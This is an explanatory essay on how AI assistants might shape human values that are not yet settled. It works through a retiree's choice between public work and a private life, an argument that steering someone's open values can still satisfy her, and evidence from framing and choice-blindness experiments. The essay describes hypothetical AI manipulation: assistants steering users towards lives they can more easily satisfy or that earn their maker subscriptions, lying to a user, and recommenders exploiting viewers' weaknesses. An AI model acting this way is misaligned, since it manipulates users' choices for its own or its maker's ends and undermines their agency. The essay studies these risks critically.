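# AI influence on human values that are not yet settled

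## Preferences, values and indeterminacy

AI influence on unsettled values is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably according to what people value. Most work in the field assumes that a person already wants something, and looks for ways an AI could learn what it is and act on it. But on some questions a person may not have settled values yet, and interacting with an AI may help form them.

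The problem has become more practical as AI systems have become more personal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and people who come to depend on AI therapists and AI partners. It criticizes much alignment research for still treating preferences as fixed targets. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that success makes the problem worse, because a user is likely to put more trust in an assistant that follows her values closely, and that trust makes it more able to shape those values.

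### Preferences, values and meta-preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone. "She prefers tea to coffee" therefore states a preference, but "she likes tea" does not, because it makes no comparison. Decision theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options A and B, she prefers A, prefers B, or considers them equally good. Someone who has no ranking of A and B, not even a tie, breaks this assumption and has a gap in her preferences.

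A value, such as honesty or the good of one's family, is more lasting than a preference, and a person uses it to judge both her options and her own preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because a ranking doesn't show why one option is preferred to another. Values such as helpfulness or beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as approving of it. In their model, a person forms preferences from her values by evaluating the options by each value separately, trying to weigh those evaluations against one another, and then deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails to produce an overall ranking. Their example is someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two overall even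 though she can evaluate both perfectly well.

Writers use "preference" and "value" differently. Kanwal and Tran describe four layers of preference (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) and observe that values shape broad patterns of choice without determining them uniquely. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, treats preferences, values and morals as the same thing at the basic level, since each expresses that some state of the world or course of action is better than another. He thinks people tell them apart by seeing their values as fundamental and bound up with who they are, and their preferences as more personal and accidental.

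A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. Teaching notes at Pomona College quote his view that forming "second-order desires" seems peculiar to human beings.

### Why alignment is often described as satisfying preferences

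A person's preference is satisfied when things are as she prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied. If she prefers that the town library stay open, and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of welfare on which a person is better off the more her preferences are satisfied. Misinformed and malevolent preferences are a problem for this view, so its defenders usually count only preferences that meet some condition, such as being ones she would have after calm and fully informed deliberation.

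Engineers have a more practical reason to work with preferences. "Human values" is too vague to program, while preferences have a well-developed mathematical theory. If a person's rankings of outcomes obey certain axioms, including completeness, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers, and a machine can maximise that function. People's choices also provide data about their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* accordingly describes the aim of alignment as minimising the divergence between people's true preferences and the learned model of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues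 reject this family of views, which they call "preferentist", and argue that an AI assistant should instead follow the norms of a good assistant.

The mathematics makes it easy to miss a gap. The usual model of human choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options this comes to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

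where U is utility and β measures how reliably the person's choices follow it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the better option almost every time. Now take a person who has no ranking of A and B and who, when pressed, picks each half the time. For any β above zero, the only utilities that fit her choices are equal ones. The model records a tie where she has a gap. The way developers collect the data does not help, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out: raters generally have to state a preference, and "these two are incomparable" is not among the permitted answers.

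A simple test distinguishes a gap from a tie. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic. The tram fare to the picnic then goes up by ten cents. If she had valued the two outings exactly equally, the increase would make her prefer bowling. Many people would still have no preference, although they would certainly prefer the cheaper picnic to the dearer one. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the same attitude as insensitivity to "mild sweetening", and notes that it can involve tortured ambivalence as well as unconcern.

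### Unknown, contradictory, changeable, indeterminate

It may be hard to say what a person values because her values are indeterminate. It may also be hard because they are unknown, contradictory or changeable, which are different problems from indeterminacy.

Values are unknown when there is a fact about what they imply that someone, perhaps the person herself, has not found out. A man who has never thought about his will might see at once, if he did, that he wants his sister to have the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of gap in a person's preferences uniquely resolvable, meaning that observation, introspection or inference would uncover exactly one ranking where there seemed to be none.

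Armstrong calls values contradictory when people have firm and strong opinions that are in conflict. One of his examples is a person who enjoys food and wants to get thin. She has both attitudes at full strength, and the difficulty is that she cannot act on both.

Armstrong calls human values changeable because they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, tribalism, new roles in life or new information, whether from fact or fiction. A woman who prefers parties to quiet evenings at twenty may have the opposite preference at fifty, and her preference may be definite at both ages. Such values are also called malleable, meaning that experience, argument or influence can change them, whether or not they were determinate beforehand. Some changeable values are also manipulable, in that capable people, and potentially advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human cognition to push them in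 a chosen direction.

Values are indeterminate on a question when no fact about the person settles what they imply. Armstrong offers the case of a nationalist who has always meant to obey the laws of his nation, and whose country then changes so much that "my nation" no longer picks out one thing. Nothing in his old loyalty need settle where it now belongs. In the Encyclopedia's terms a gap of this sort is multiply resolvable: he could extend his values to cover the new case in several ways, and it is genuinely undetermined which he will end up with. (The entry also lists gaps that a person cannot resolve at all, and suggests the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.)

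Armstrong calls this last condition "underdefined", which he defines a little more loosely. People's values are underdefined when they have no strong opinion on something and their opinion can be very different depending on how one phrases it. This definition describes symptoms that could also appear in someone whose preference exists but is unknown, since a person who has not examined her own mind may also give different answers on different days. A year later, in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he made the stronger claim that people facing a situation they have never considered "don't actually have preferences here". The answer they reach depends on such things as the order in which they receive the information and the category the case seems to fit. He thought the other kinds of mess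 were relatively easy for an AI designer to handle, but this one was not.

Armstrong sees no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values, because a case moves gradually from the first towards the second as two conflicting attitudes grow firmer. The line between unknown and indeterminate values is sharp in principle but hard to find in practice. The ten-cent test does not show where it falls, because a person who doesn't know her own ranking might be just as unmoved by a small improvement. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) agrees with most philosophers in the area that some choices stay hard even when the chooser knows all the relevant facts. A minority, the epistemicists, reply that these choices are hard only because of ignorance. Experiments on how unstable people's stated preferences are provide relevant evidence but don't obviously settle the dispute.

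### Mara and her twin

Mara has just retired. She is in good health and has a pension that will cover any life she is likely to want. She asks an AI assistant how she should spend the next ten years.

Two ways of living appeal to Mara. She could give her time to public work in her town, where the school board is short of members and nobody is running the flood committee. Or she could live privately and enjoy the stories, games and music that the assistant makes to her taste, for as long as she wants them. She wants to be useful to other people and to enjoy the years she has left. Each life serves both values to some degree, but nothing in her determines how much usefulness is worth how much enjoyment.

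By stipulation, Mara knows the relevant facts about both lives. She has no hidden ranking that a better interviewer would bring out, and no meta-preference, such as a wish to become more public-spirited, that would settle the choice. She also doesn't value the two lives equally. If she did, an offer from the town to pay her bus fares would make her prefer public work to the private life, since she would rather do public work with the fares than without them. But even with the offer, she would not rank one life above the other. Whether real people are ever in quite this position is a separate question.

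Mara's choice has a famous precedent in Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the war, a pupil of his had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who lived only for him. Christian charity left open whom he owed the greater love, and either choice risked breaking Kant's rule never to treat people merely as means. Sartre thought such values may be "too abstract to determine the particular, concrete case". The pupil tried to consult his feelings, but only staying could have proved that he loved his mother enough to stay. Asking for advice did not settle the matter either, because he chose his adviser and knew more or less what that adviser would say. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose. Mara may have much less idea of what her adviser will say, and her adviser also supplies one of the two lives she is choosing between.

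A completion is one way of filling the gaps in a person's values that fits everything already settled in them. Mara's completions therefore describe what she could come to prefer without giving up anything she already holds. Suppose she could also go back to her old office job, and she firmly ranks both other lives above it. She then has two settled rankings and one open comparison, which is between those two lives.

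| Comparison | Mara now | Public completion | Private completion | Tied completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public work or the office | Public work | Public work | Public work | Public work |
| Private life or the office | Private life | Private life | Private life | Private life |
| Public work or private life | Open | Public work | Private life | Equally good |

There are thirteen ways to rank three options if ties are allowed. Ten of them conflict with Mara's existing preferences, because they rank the office level with or above a life she prefers to it. The other three are her completions.

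The idea comes from decision theory. According to Bales and colleagues, Hare proposed that an option is rational to choose if at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. Bales and colleagues reject that rule for gambles. When the agent knows what each option brings, as Mara does, their own approach gives the same result as Hare's. She may rationally take up public work or the private life, but not go back to the office. Neither theory determines which of the two lives she should pick.

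Mara's twin has the same pension, lives in the same town and uses the same assistant, but she firmly prefers the public work. Her existing ranking is the only completion of her values on these options, so if the assistant talked her into the private life, it would be working against her preference. If it talked Mara into the private life, it would not contradict any ranking she held, and it could then give her exactly what she had come to want.

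Influence of this kind is steering if it selects, for reasons that are not the person's own, which completion she ends up with. Mara's assistant might steer her and still pass the satisfaction test, the rule that an AI does right by a person if it violates none of her settled values and fulfils the preferences she comes to have. Does an AI wrong someone if it steers her on a question her values leave open and then gives her what she has come to prefer? If so, can anyone state a limit on such influence that is definite enough to distinguish steering from ordinary help and advice?

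## The argument that an AI can steer people and still satisfy them

The case for answering no to the first of those questions, and saying that steering need not wrong anyone, has four premises.

1. Some questions are open in a person's values, so her values have more than one completion.
2. The satisfaction test is the right test of whether an AI does right by her.
3. A persuasive enough AI can bring about whichever completion it chooses.
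4. Completions differ in how easily an AI can satisfy them, or in whom they serve.

An AI can therefore choose a completion of a person's unsettled values for its own reasons or its maker's, bring it about, and satisfy the preferences that result, while passing the test throughout.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that an AI could do this, and premise 4 explains why it might. A reader who trusts the satisfaction test can take the argument as a defence of steering, while one who finds the conclusion unacceptable can take it as evidence that a premise is false. Premise 2 is the most obvious candidate. Kanwal and Tran in effect object to it when they write that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not show whether a system respects human agency or gets compliance by shaping what people want.

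### Mara's numbers

Suppose that Mara, left alone, is equally likely to end up wanting a life of public work or one of stories, games and music. If she wants public work, the assistant can satisfy her to 6 out of 10, because committees are slow and it can give only limited help. If she wants stories, games and music, it can satisfy her to 9, because it makes them itself.

Leaving her alone: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5

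Steering her to the private life: 9

Steering her conflicts with none of her settled rankings, so an assistant built to satisfy her as fully as possible will steer her. If p is the chance that she would have come to want public work by herself, her expected satisfaction is 6p + 9(1 − p) if the assistant leaves her alone, and steering raises it by 3p. The gain is therefore largest when she was most likely to choose public work without steering. It is 2.7 points if that chance was 90% and 0.3 points if it was 10%.

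The argument also works if the assistant can make the private life more likely but can't guarantee it, so Premise 3 is stronger than it needs to be. If the assistant raises the chance of that life from 50% to only 70%, her expected satisfaction still rises from 7.5 to 8.1.

With Mara's twin, the assistant can again reach 6 if she keeps her preference for public work and 9 if it talks her into the private life. This 3-point gain is twice what it gets from steering Mara. But changing the twin's preference violates a settled value, so it fails the test.

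An assistant could also steer people to serve its maker's interests. Suppose Mara would be equally satisfied, at 8, in either life, but the assistant's maker earns a subscription only from the private one. The satisfaction test then favors neither life, so the maker could choose based on revenue. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system's own objectives becoming encoded in its users' preferences after long interaction. Laundering would be especially hard to spot in Mara's case, because she has no earlier preference on the question to compare with the new one.

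Comparing the 9 and the 6 is a problem because they come from two different sets of preferences. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged. But if the designer doubles the scores for the Mara who wants public work, her 6 becomes a 12, and the assistant should now steer her towards the flood committee. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong expects an AI with the instruction "satisfy human preferences" to prefer that people hold whichever values it can most easily score highly on. Those values depend on how the designer scaled each utility function. The scaling makes no difference unless the AI can change what people value, in which case an arbitrary choice of units may decide how Mara spends her retirement.

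Armstrong hoped to use this sensitivity to detect manipulation, reasoning that if rescaling changes the values people end up with, the AI is probably manipulating them. He then found that this test would miss an AI that turned a person into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, because this would score well under many different scales.

So premise 4 looks safe if it means only that some completions of Mara's values are easier for an AI to serve than others. The claim that steering leaves Mara *better* satisfied requires a common scale for comparing how satisfied two possible versions of her would be, and her present values don't supply one.

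### Better off, as judged by themselves

Premise 2 should appeal to anyone who worries about machines imposing their own idea of a good life, because it leaves the judgment to Mara. It has a close precedent in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that push people towards one option without removing the others, on the condition that they make people better off as judged by themselves.

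This works well when people already know what they want, as with a text message reminding a heart patient to take his medicine. But *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) also describes people much more like Mara. Mary would prefer whichever health plan was her default, whether it was cheap and basic or expensive with better cover. Thomas is unsure about a risky operation and would follow his doctor's advice, whether it was to have the operation or to refuse it. Whichever way they are nudged, Mary and Thomas will say that they are better off.

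Sunstein accepts that he cannot use his criterion to choose between the two worlds, but points out that it still excludes some nudges. If a cafeteria puts the salads at the front and a customer who takes one doesn't like it, the nudge fails the criterion. To choose among the nudges that pass, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people tend to pick when they choose actively.

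I doubt that either would settle Mara's case.

She is already informed, and a finding that most informed retirees choose public work would be little evidence of what her own values imply. Comparing the welfare in each life seems to require a way to weigh usefulness against enjoyment, which she lacks. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy with either choice. They think facts about welfare may still resolve such cases, but grant that there are serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared.

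Counting only informed preferences, another common fix, doesn't change Mara's case either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it also avoids the harder question of how an AI should help someone whose informed preferences change.

### Steering, deception and overwriting

Steering differs from deceiving someone about how she can get what she wants. Suppose the assistant falsely tells Mara's twin that the flood committee has disbanded, so she stays at home with her games. She still prefers a life of public work, and the lie has kept her from it.

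An AI can also leave people worse off by their own standards without lying to them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for each user out of 1,000. The users had fixed preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A recommender that knew both, and aimed only to get videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% for one that always picked the video the user would most prefer. On a scale where zero is the value of doing something else instead, the first recommender left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. This scale could not have measured the harm if the recommender had also changed what users liked.

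Overwriting a settled value is a separate case. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free, but a government nudge leads him to adopt. He bonds with the child, his preference reverses, and he is glad of the nudge. Judged only by his later preferences, the nudge was acceptable. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong because the government pushed him towards an end he didn't have, knowing that his ends would change.

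The satisfaction test gives the verdict Pettigrew wants because it also protects what a person has settled beforehand. The same is true of his example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she went ahead, but at present she firmly prefers to wait three months. In both cases the test protects an earlier preference. Mara has no such preference, so she has nothing to object to beforehand and is content afterwards.

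### Armstrong's dilemma

Premise 1, about people, is connected to premise 3, about the power of AI. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong argues that people's answers to new questions depend on contingent facts, and that this creates a dilemma. If such facts determine our future values, a sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent can manipulate the values by manipulating the facts. But without a process involving contingent facts, our values remain underdetermined, and an agent trying to maximise them "wouldn't know what to do".

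For Mara, the contingent fact might be a neighbour's remark, a week of rain, or which of the two lives the assistant describes first. If the assistant's target can depend on such facts, the assistant can change its own target, for example by choosing which life to describe first. Limiting the target to what Mara already values would prevent this, but it would leave the assistant with no target on this question, because her values don't yet settle it.

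*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), a formal treatment of AI systems that learn their goals while acting on them, describes one way out of the manipulation half of the dilemma. It calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" when the goal the AI learns depends only on the environment and is outside the AI's control, so the AI cannot manipulate the process. This works only if the environment contains an answer for the AI to learn, and Mara's values don't contain one. A designer could stipulate one, such as whatever Mara would have come to prefer without the assistant, but the designer would then be deciding how to fill the gap.

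The dilemma makes it hard to demand that an AI help with open questions without influencing them, but it doesn't show that the AI must choose the outcome. If an assistant knows Mara will lean towards whichever life she hears about first, it could toss a coin to decide the order. Armstrong concludes that there will be several safe ways to resolve underdetermined values and that choosing among them is not value-free, but he leaves open who should choose.

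### What "no violation" means

The argument relies on the claim that steering Mara violates none of her values, but this claim is ambiguous. Terms from Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) help explain the ambiguity. A sharpening is an acceptable way of making an indeterminate matter precise. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

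Mara's completions can serve as the sharpenings. An act fails on a completion if that completion ranks the result below something else the assistant could have brought about, and otherwise it passes. On the permissive reading, an act is wrong only if it fails on every completion, while on the strict reading it is allowed only if it passes on all of them.

| The assistant leads Mara to | Public completion | Private completion | Tied completion | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
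|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public work | Approves | Condemns | Approves | Allowed | Wrong |
| The private life | Condemns | Approves | Approves | Allowed | Wrong |
| Her old office job | Condemns | Condemns | Condemns | Wrong | Wrong |

The argument depends on the permissive reading, because steering Mara is wrong on the strict one. But the strict reading also forbids every other option, including leaving her alone. Leaving her alone gives her an even chance of the two lives, which is worse than a certain private life on the private completion and worse than certain public work on the public completion. Rules that require unanimous approval can avoid this problem by comparing each act only with inaction. The two readings agree about the twin, who has only one completion.

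Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, gives a reason to prefer something like the permissive reading. He imagines someone with a bag of goods who can turn left to an arts charity or right to a homeless charity, when no fact settles how much art is worth one night of someone sleeping rough. The person can follow the advice "do either" but not "do neither". Williams concludes that a choice is permissible if and only if it is not determinately impermissible.

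However, "not determinately a violation" is weaker than "determinately no violation", and another of Williams's examples shows why the difference matters. You have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you have only a blue spoon and a greenish-bluish fork. Bringing the fork would not determinately break the promise, but surely you should bring the spoon, which would determinately keep it. Williams uses this case against two rival theories that permit bringing either one, and argues that his own version of the rule avoids the problem.

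If only the life Mara ends up with matters, her assistant has no option like the spoon, one that is determinately no violation, because each life is worse than the other on some completion of her values. If it also matters how she gets there, describing both lives accurately and letting her choose might be such an option, and steering her would be like bringing the fork. This difference affects the satisfaction test only if she has a settled value about how others may influence her. Whether it matters even without such a value is a moral question that the logic of indeterminacy does not settle.

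There is also a difference between what Mara may choose and what others may choose for her. In Williams's earlier paper, a wholly selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, will be him. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays a small sum now. Investing is worth +100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while refusing is worth +10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't. If Alpha had a 50% chance of survival, he could average these figures, get 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and invest. But because his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to average with. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which, like Hare's rule for completions, permits an option if at least one sharpening favours it. Under this rule, Alpha may invest or refuse, but this does not mean that the broker may decide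 for him. The assistant is in the broker's position, so the argument for steering needs a further reason to give it Alpha's freedom to choose.

Williams also suggests that Alpha should choose at random, with odds that match the share of sharpenings favouring each option. If Mara did this, giving equal weight to the public and private completions and ignoring the tied one, her expected satisfaction would be 7.5. An assistant that maximises satisfaction would count her free choice as a loss of 1.5 points.

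The permissive reading also has to apply to a whole series of steps, because steps that are each permissible can add up to a violation. Suppose the town is paying Mara's bus fares, and the assistant moves her from public work to the private life, then back to public work without the fares. If her values stay open throughout, neither move is worse on every completion of them. Yet she ends up doing public work without the fares when she could have kept them, and that is worse on every completion. Williams makes the general point that resolving an indeterminate question one way and later the opposite way can leave a person determinately worse off.

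If the assistant has instead changed her preference, she now firmly prefers the private life, and the satisfaction test protects that preference like any other. A second assistant that tried to talk her back into public work would fail the test. The test therefore protects the preference produced by whichever assistant steers her first.

### Preferences against being steered

One objection is that people mind being steered. Mara has no meta-preference that settles which life to lead, but she could have one about how she comes to decide. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that research on AI influence should take account of such "preference-change preferences", and they distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. Gârbacea's example is that many people prefer not to be trapped in filter bubbles. If Mara has a settled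 wish not to let a company's software choose her way of life, then steering her violates a settled value, and the argument does not apply to her.

Some people would rather choose badly by themselves than choose well when nudged, and Pettigrew shows how a test could take this preference into account. Such a person may later be glad of her choice but not of having been nudged into it, so the test should cover her view of both.

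But a person may also have no meta-preference on a question, or an unsettled one. Mara asked the assistant for advice, so she presumably doesn't object to all influence. She may never have considered whether it matters that the assistant described the private life first, or more vividly. Armstrong expects people's opinions at this level to be even more subject to random influences than their ordinary opinions, because most people have not thought about them. An assistant could also steer the meta-preference itself, so that Mara comes to welcome its guidance and says so when asked. One of the constraints that Kanwal and Tran propose has a similar weakness. It requires that a person endorse the course of events from the standpoint of her final preferences, which in a case like Mara's are the ones the steering produced.

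The strength of the objection probably depends on the kind of steering. Many people would object at once if told plainly that an assistant had picked their way of life to keep them subscribed, and it seems reasonable to say they had a settled value against this all along. It is less clear that they have a settled view about an assistant that nudged them towards the life it could help them enjoy more.

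## Whether human values lack determinate content

The example stipulates that Mara's values are open, but Premise 1 is true only if real people are like her on at least some questions. Some of the support for it comes from experiments in which people's answers depend on things that should make no difference to what they value. The rest comes from AI theory, where several writers argue that even a complete record of a person's behavior would fit many different accounts of what she wants.

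No experiment can directly show a gap in someone's values, because unstable answers can also come from carelessness, a misread question, or a view the person holds but fails to recall. Useful experiments make some of these other explanations unlikely.

### Answers that depend on how people are asked

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* opens with a survey of Americans, which Armstrong dates to 1950. Pollsters asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the USA, and whether American journalists should be free to report from the USSR. The share who agreed depended heavily on which question came first.

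| Order of questions | Communist journalists in the USA | American journalists in the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

Assuming the two groups of respondents were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communists differently if the question order had changed. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because it should affect both groups equally. Armstrong gives no sample size, but chance would rarely produce a 37-point gap in a survey of ordinary size.

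*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1983 article by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig for effects of this kind. The article's title, *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life*, suggests that they occur because someone who has just claimed access for her own country's reporters feels bound to offer it to the other side's. That might seem to remove the indeterminacy, since respondents may have valued even-handedness all along and only needed a reminder.

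But a country can be even-handed by admitting both sets of journalists or by excluding both. When the question about communists came first, support for admitting American journalists fell from 90% to 66%, perhaps because some people who had refused access to communists felt they could no longer demand it for Americans. A respondent might care about a free press, national security and fairness without ever having fixed how much each one counts. Both policies are then completions of her values, and the order of the questions determines which one she chooses. The percentages fit this reading well, although they don't show how many respondents it describes. It doesn't describe everyone, because at least 30% of the people who heard the question about communists first must have wanted access for American journalists and refused it to communists.

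In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then named the most she would pay. A random device decided which answer would count towards a real purchase, so students had an incentive to answer truthfully. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

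The three economists explain this by supposing that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her first answer is a more or less arbitrary point in that range, but she keeps her later answers consistent with it. In the terms used for Mara, the ranking of the two wines is settled, the price of each is open within limits, and an irrelevant number determines the completion.

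The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the wine, so the economists ran another test with an unpleasant noise. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, mostly students, and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear more. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and the difference did not shrink over nine rounds. In auctions with 53 other students, bidders in the same group moved towards a common price, but groups with different starting figures settled on different prices.

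First answers, though arbitrary, also influenced later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after hearing a different suggested payment for each. Some heard 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the others heard the reverse. For the last noise, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, although they had just heard 90, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

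The students may, however, have had a settled view of the noise itself. Ninety of them ranked it against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering that the milk was off. Their social security numbers had greatly affected the payments they demanded (an average of $3.55 for low numbers and $5.76 for high ones), but had no detectable effect on this ranking. Perhaps they knew quite well how bad the noise was and lacked only a settled way to put a dollar value on it.

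But Mara also lacks a rate of exchange, and people can lack one even when no money is involved. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, after sampling both. To avoid the drink, those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, goes further, reporting three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after a sample.

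One team of economists reported that they could not replicate the pricing results, though Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original. Other experiments, often with modified procedures, found weaker effects, and at least one large experiment found none. The effect is probably less reliable than the keyboard prices suggest.

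The stakes in these studies were also small. Kanwal and Tran review evidence from more serious choices, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, even though the two figures carry the same information. A patient who noticed this would see that her two answers should agree, but this would not tell her which one to keep.

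### Malleable answers and open ones

If people have settled moral opinions, they should at least notice when someone swaps them for their opposites. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this on 160 people walking through a park. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated current controversies. The experimenter then asked them to turn back a page and explain three of their answers.

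By then a hidden slip of paper had come away from the page, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to monitor it. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants failed to correct at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

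People may miss a reversal only through inattention, since they tend to trust a form they filled in a minute ago. Inattention less easily explains why the new opinion lasts. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 participants rate Swedish political issues on a tablet, which moved some of their answers to the other side of the scale. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained "their" answer aloud. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. *How to change the opinion on opinion change* cites this persistence to rebut the objection that opinions in such studies are so shallow that they are more or less random. It also reports that people missed the reversals in every cultural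 setting studied. A news report by Ellwood (2020), *Psychologists find false attitude feedback can sway polarized voters*, says that false feedback can also move polarised voters towards the centre.

These results are good evidence that moral and political opinions are malleable, but weaker evidence that the opinions were indeterminate, because a trick can also change a definite opinion. If a participant really opposed surveillance, the experimenter replaced one of her values rather than completing them, as Mara's assistant would if it talked her twin into the private life.

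Some of the details favour indeterminacy. In the park, people were more likely to catch a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed. Kanwal and Tran likewise find that making a choice changes a person's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. We would expect this if the procedure worked mainly by filling gaps in people's values. But participants also missed 31% of reversals when their original answers were at the ends of the scale, and those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. So either an emphatic answer is a poor sign of a settled value, or people can be tricked out of settled values rather easily. In either case, an AI that looked for hesitation to find the open questions would go wrong.

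Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that such opinions are not real, because that would imply that half of Sweden has no articulated attitude to the most visible moral issues of the day. They also suggest that some openness may be sensible, since a person might reasonably question whether she is entitled to an extreme view of a conflict as long and complicated as the one between Israel and the Palestinians. Some attitudes are also stable. Strandberg and colleagues cite research that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party allegiance stayed the same.

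### Many accounts of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an AI cannot work out people's values from their behaviour alone, however much of it the AI sees.

They make the AI's task easier by assuming that it already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which is her policy, π. The AI is trying to find her reward function R, which assigns a number to how much she values each action in each situation. But people make mistakes, so the AI also needs a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce what she does, that is, if p(R) = π.

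Every reward function passes this test with some planner, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. If Mara's twin always chooses public work over the private life, at least three accounts of her fit those choices.

| Account of the twin | Value of public work | Value of private life | Planner | An AI that believed it would give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does what she values most | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher number | Public work |
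| She does what she values least | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower number | The private life |
| She values nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks public work, whatever the numbers | Either |

All three predict the same choice. They are also easy to construct for a lifetime of choices, so watching her for longer would not rule any of them out. The AI cannot safely hedge either, because if it has no idea which reward function is right, whatever it does will fall short of the best outcome under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

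Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that preferring the simplest of these accounts doesn't help to rule out the two that seem silly. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Given any account that fits, a short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) recovers the policy. So no account can be much simpler than the policy itself.
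2. Each account in the table needs only the policy and a few short instructions, such as "pick the highest number" and "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else". All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. It takes very little code to reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner aim for the opposite. So every account has a backwards twin that is about equally simple, including the account we would think correct.
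4. An account that we would think correct is probably more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to record exactly how the person is biased. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects her offers for chocolate more than her offers for wine.
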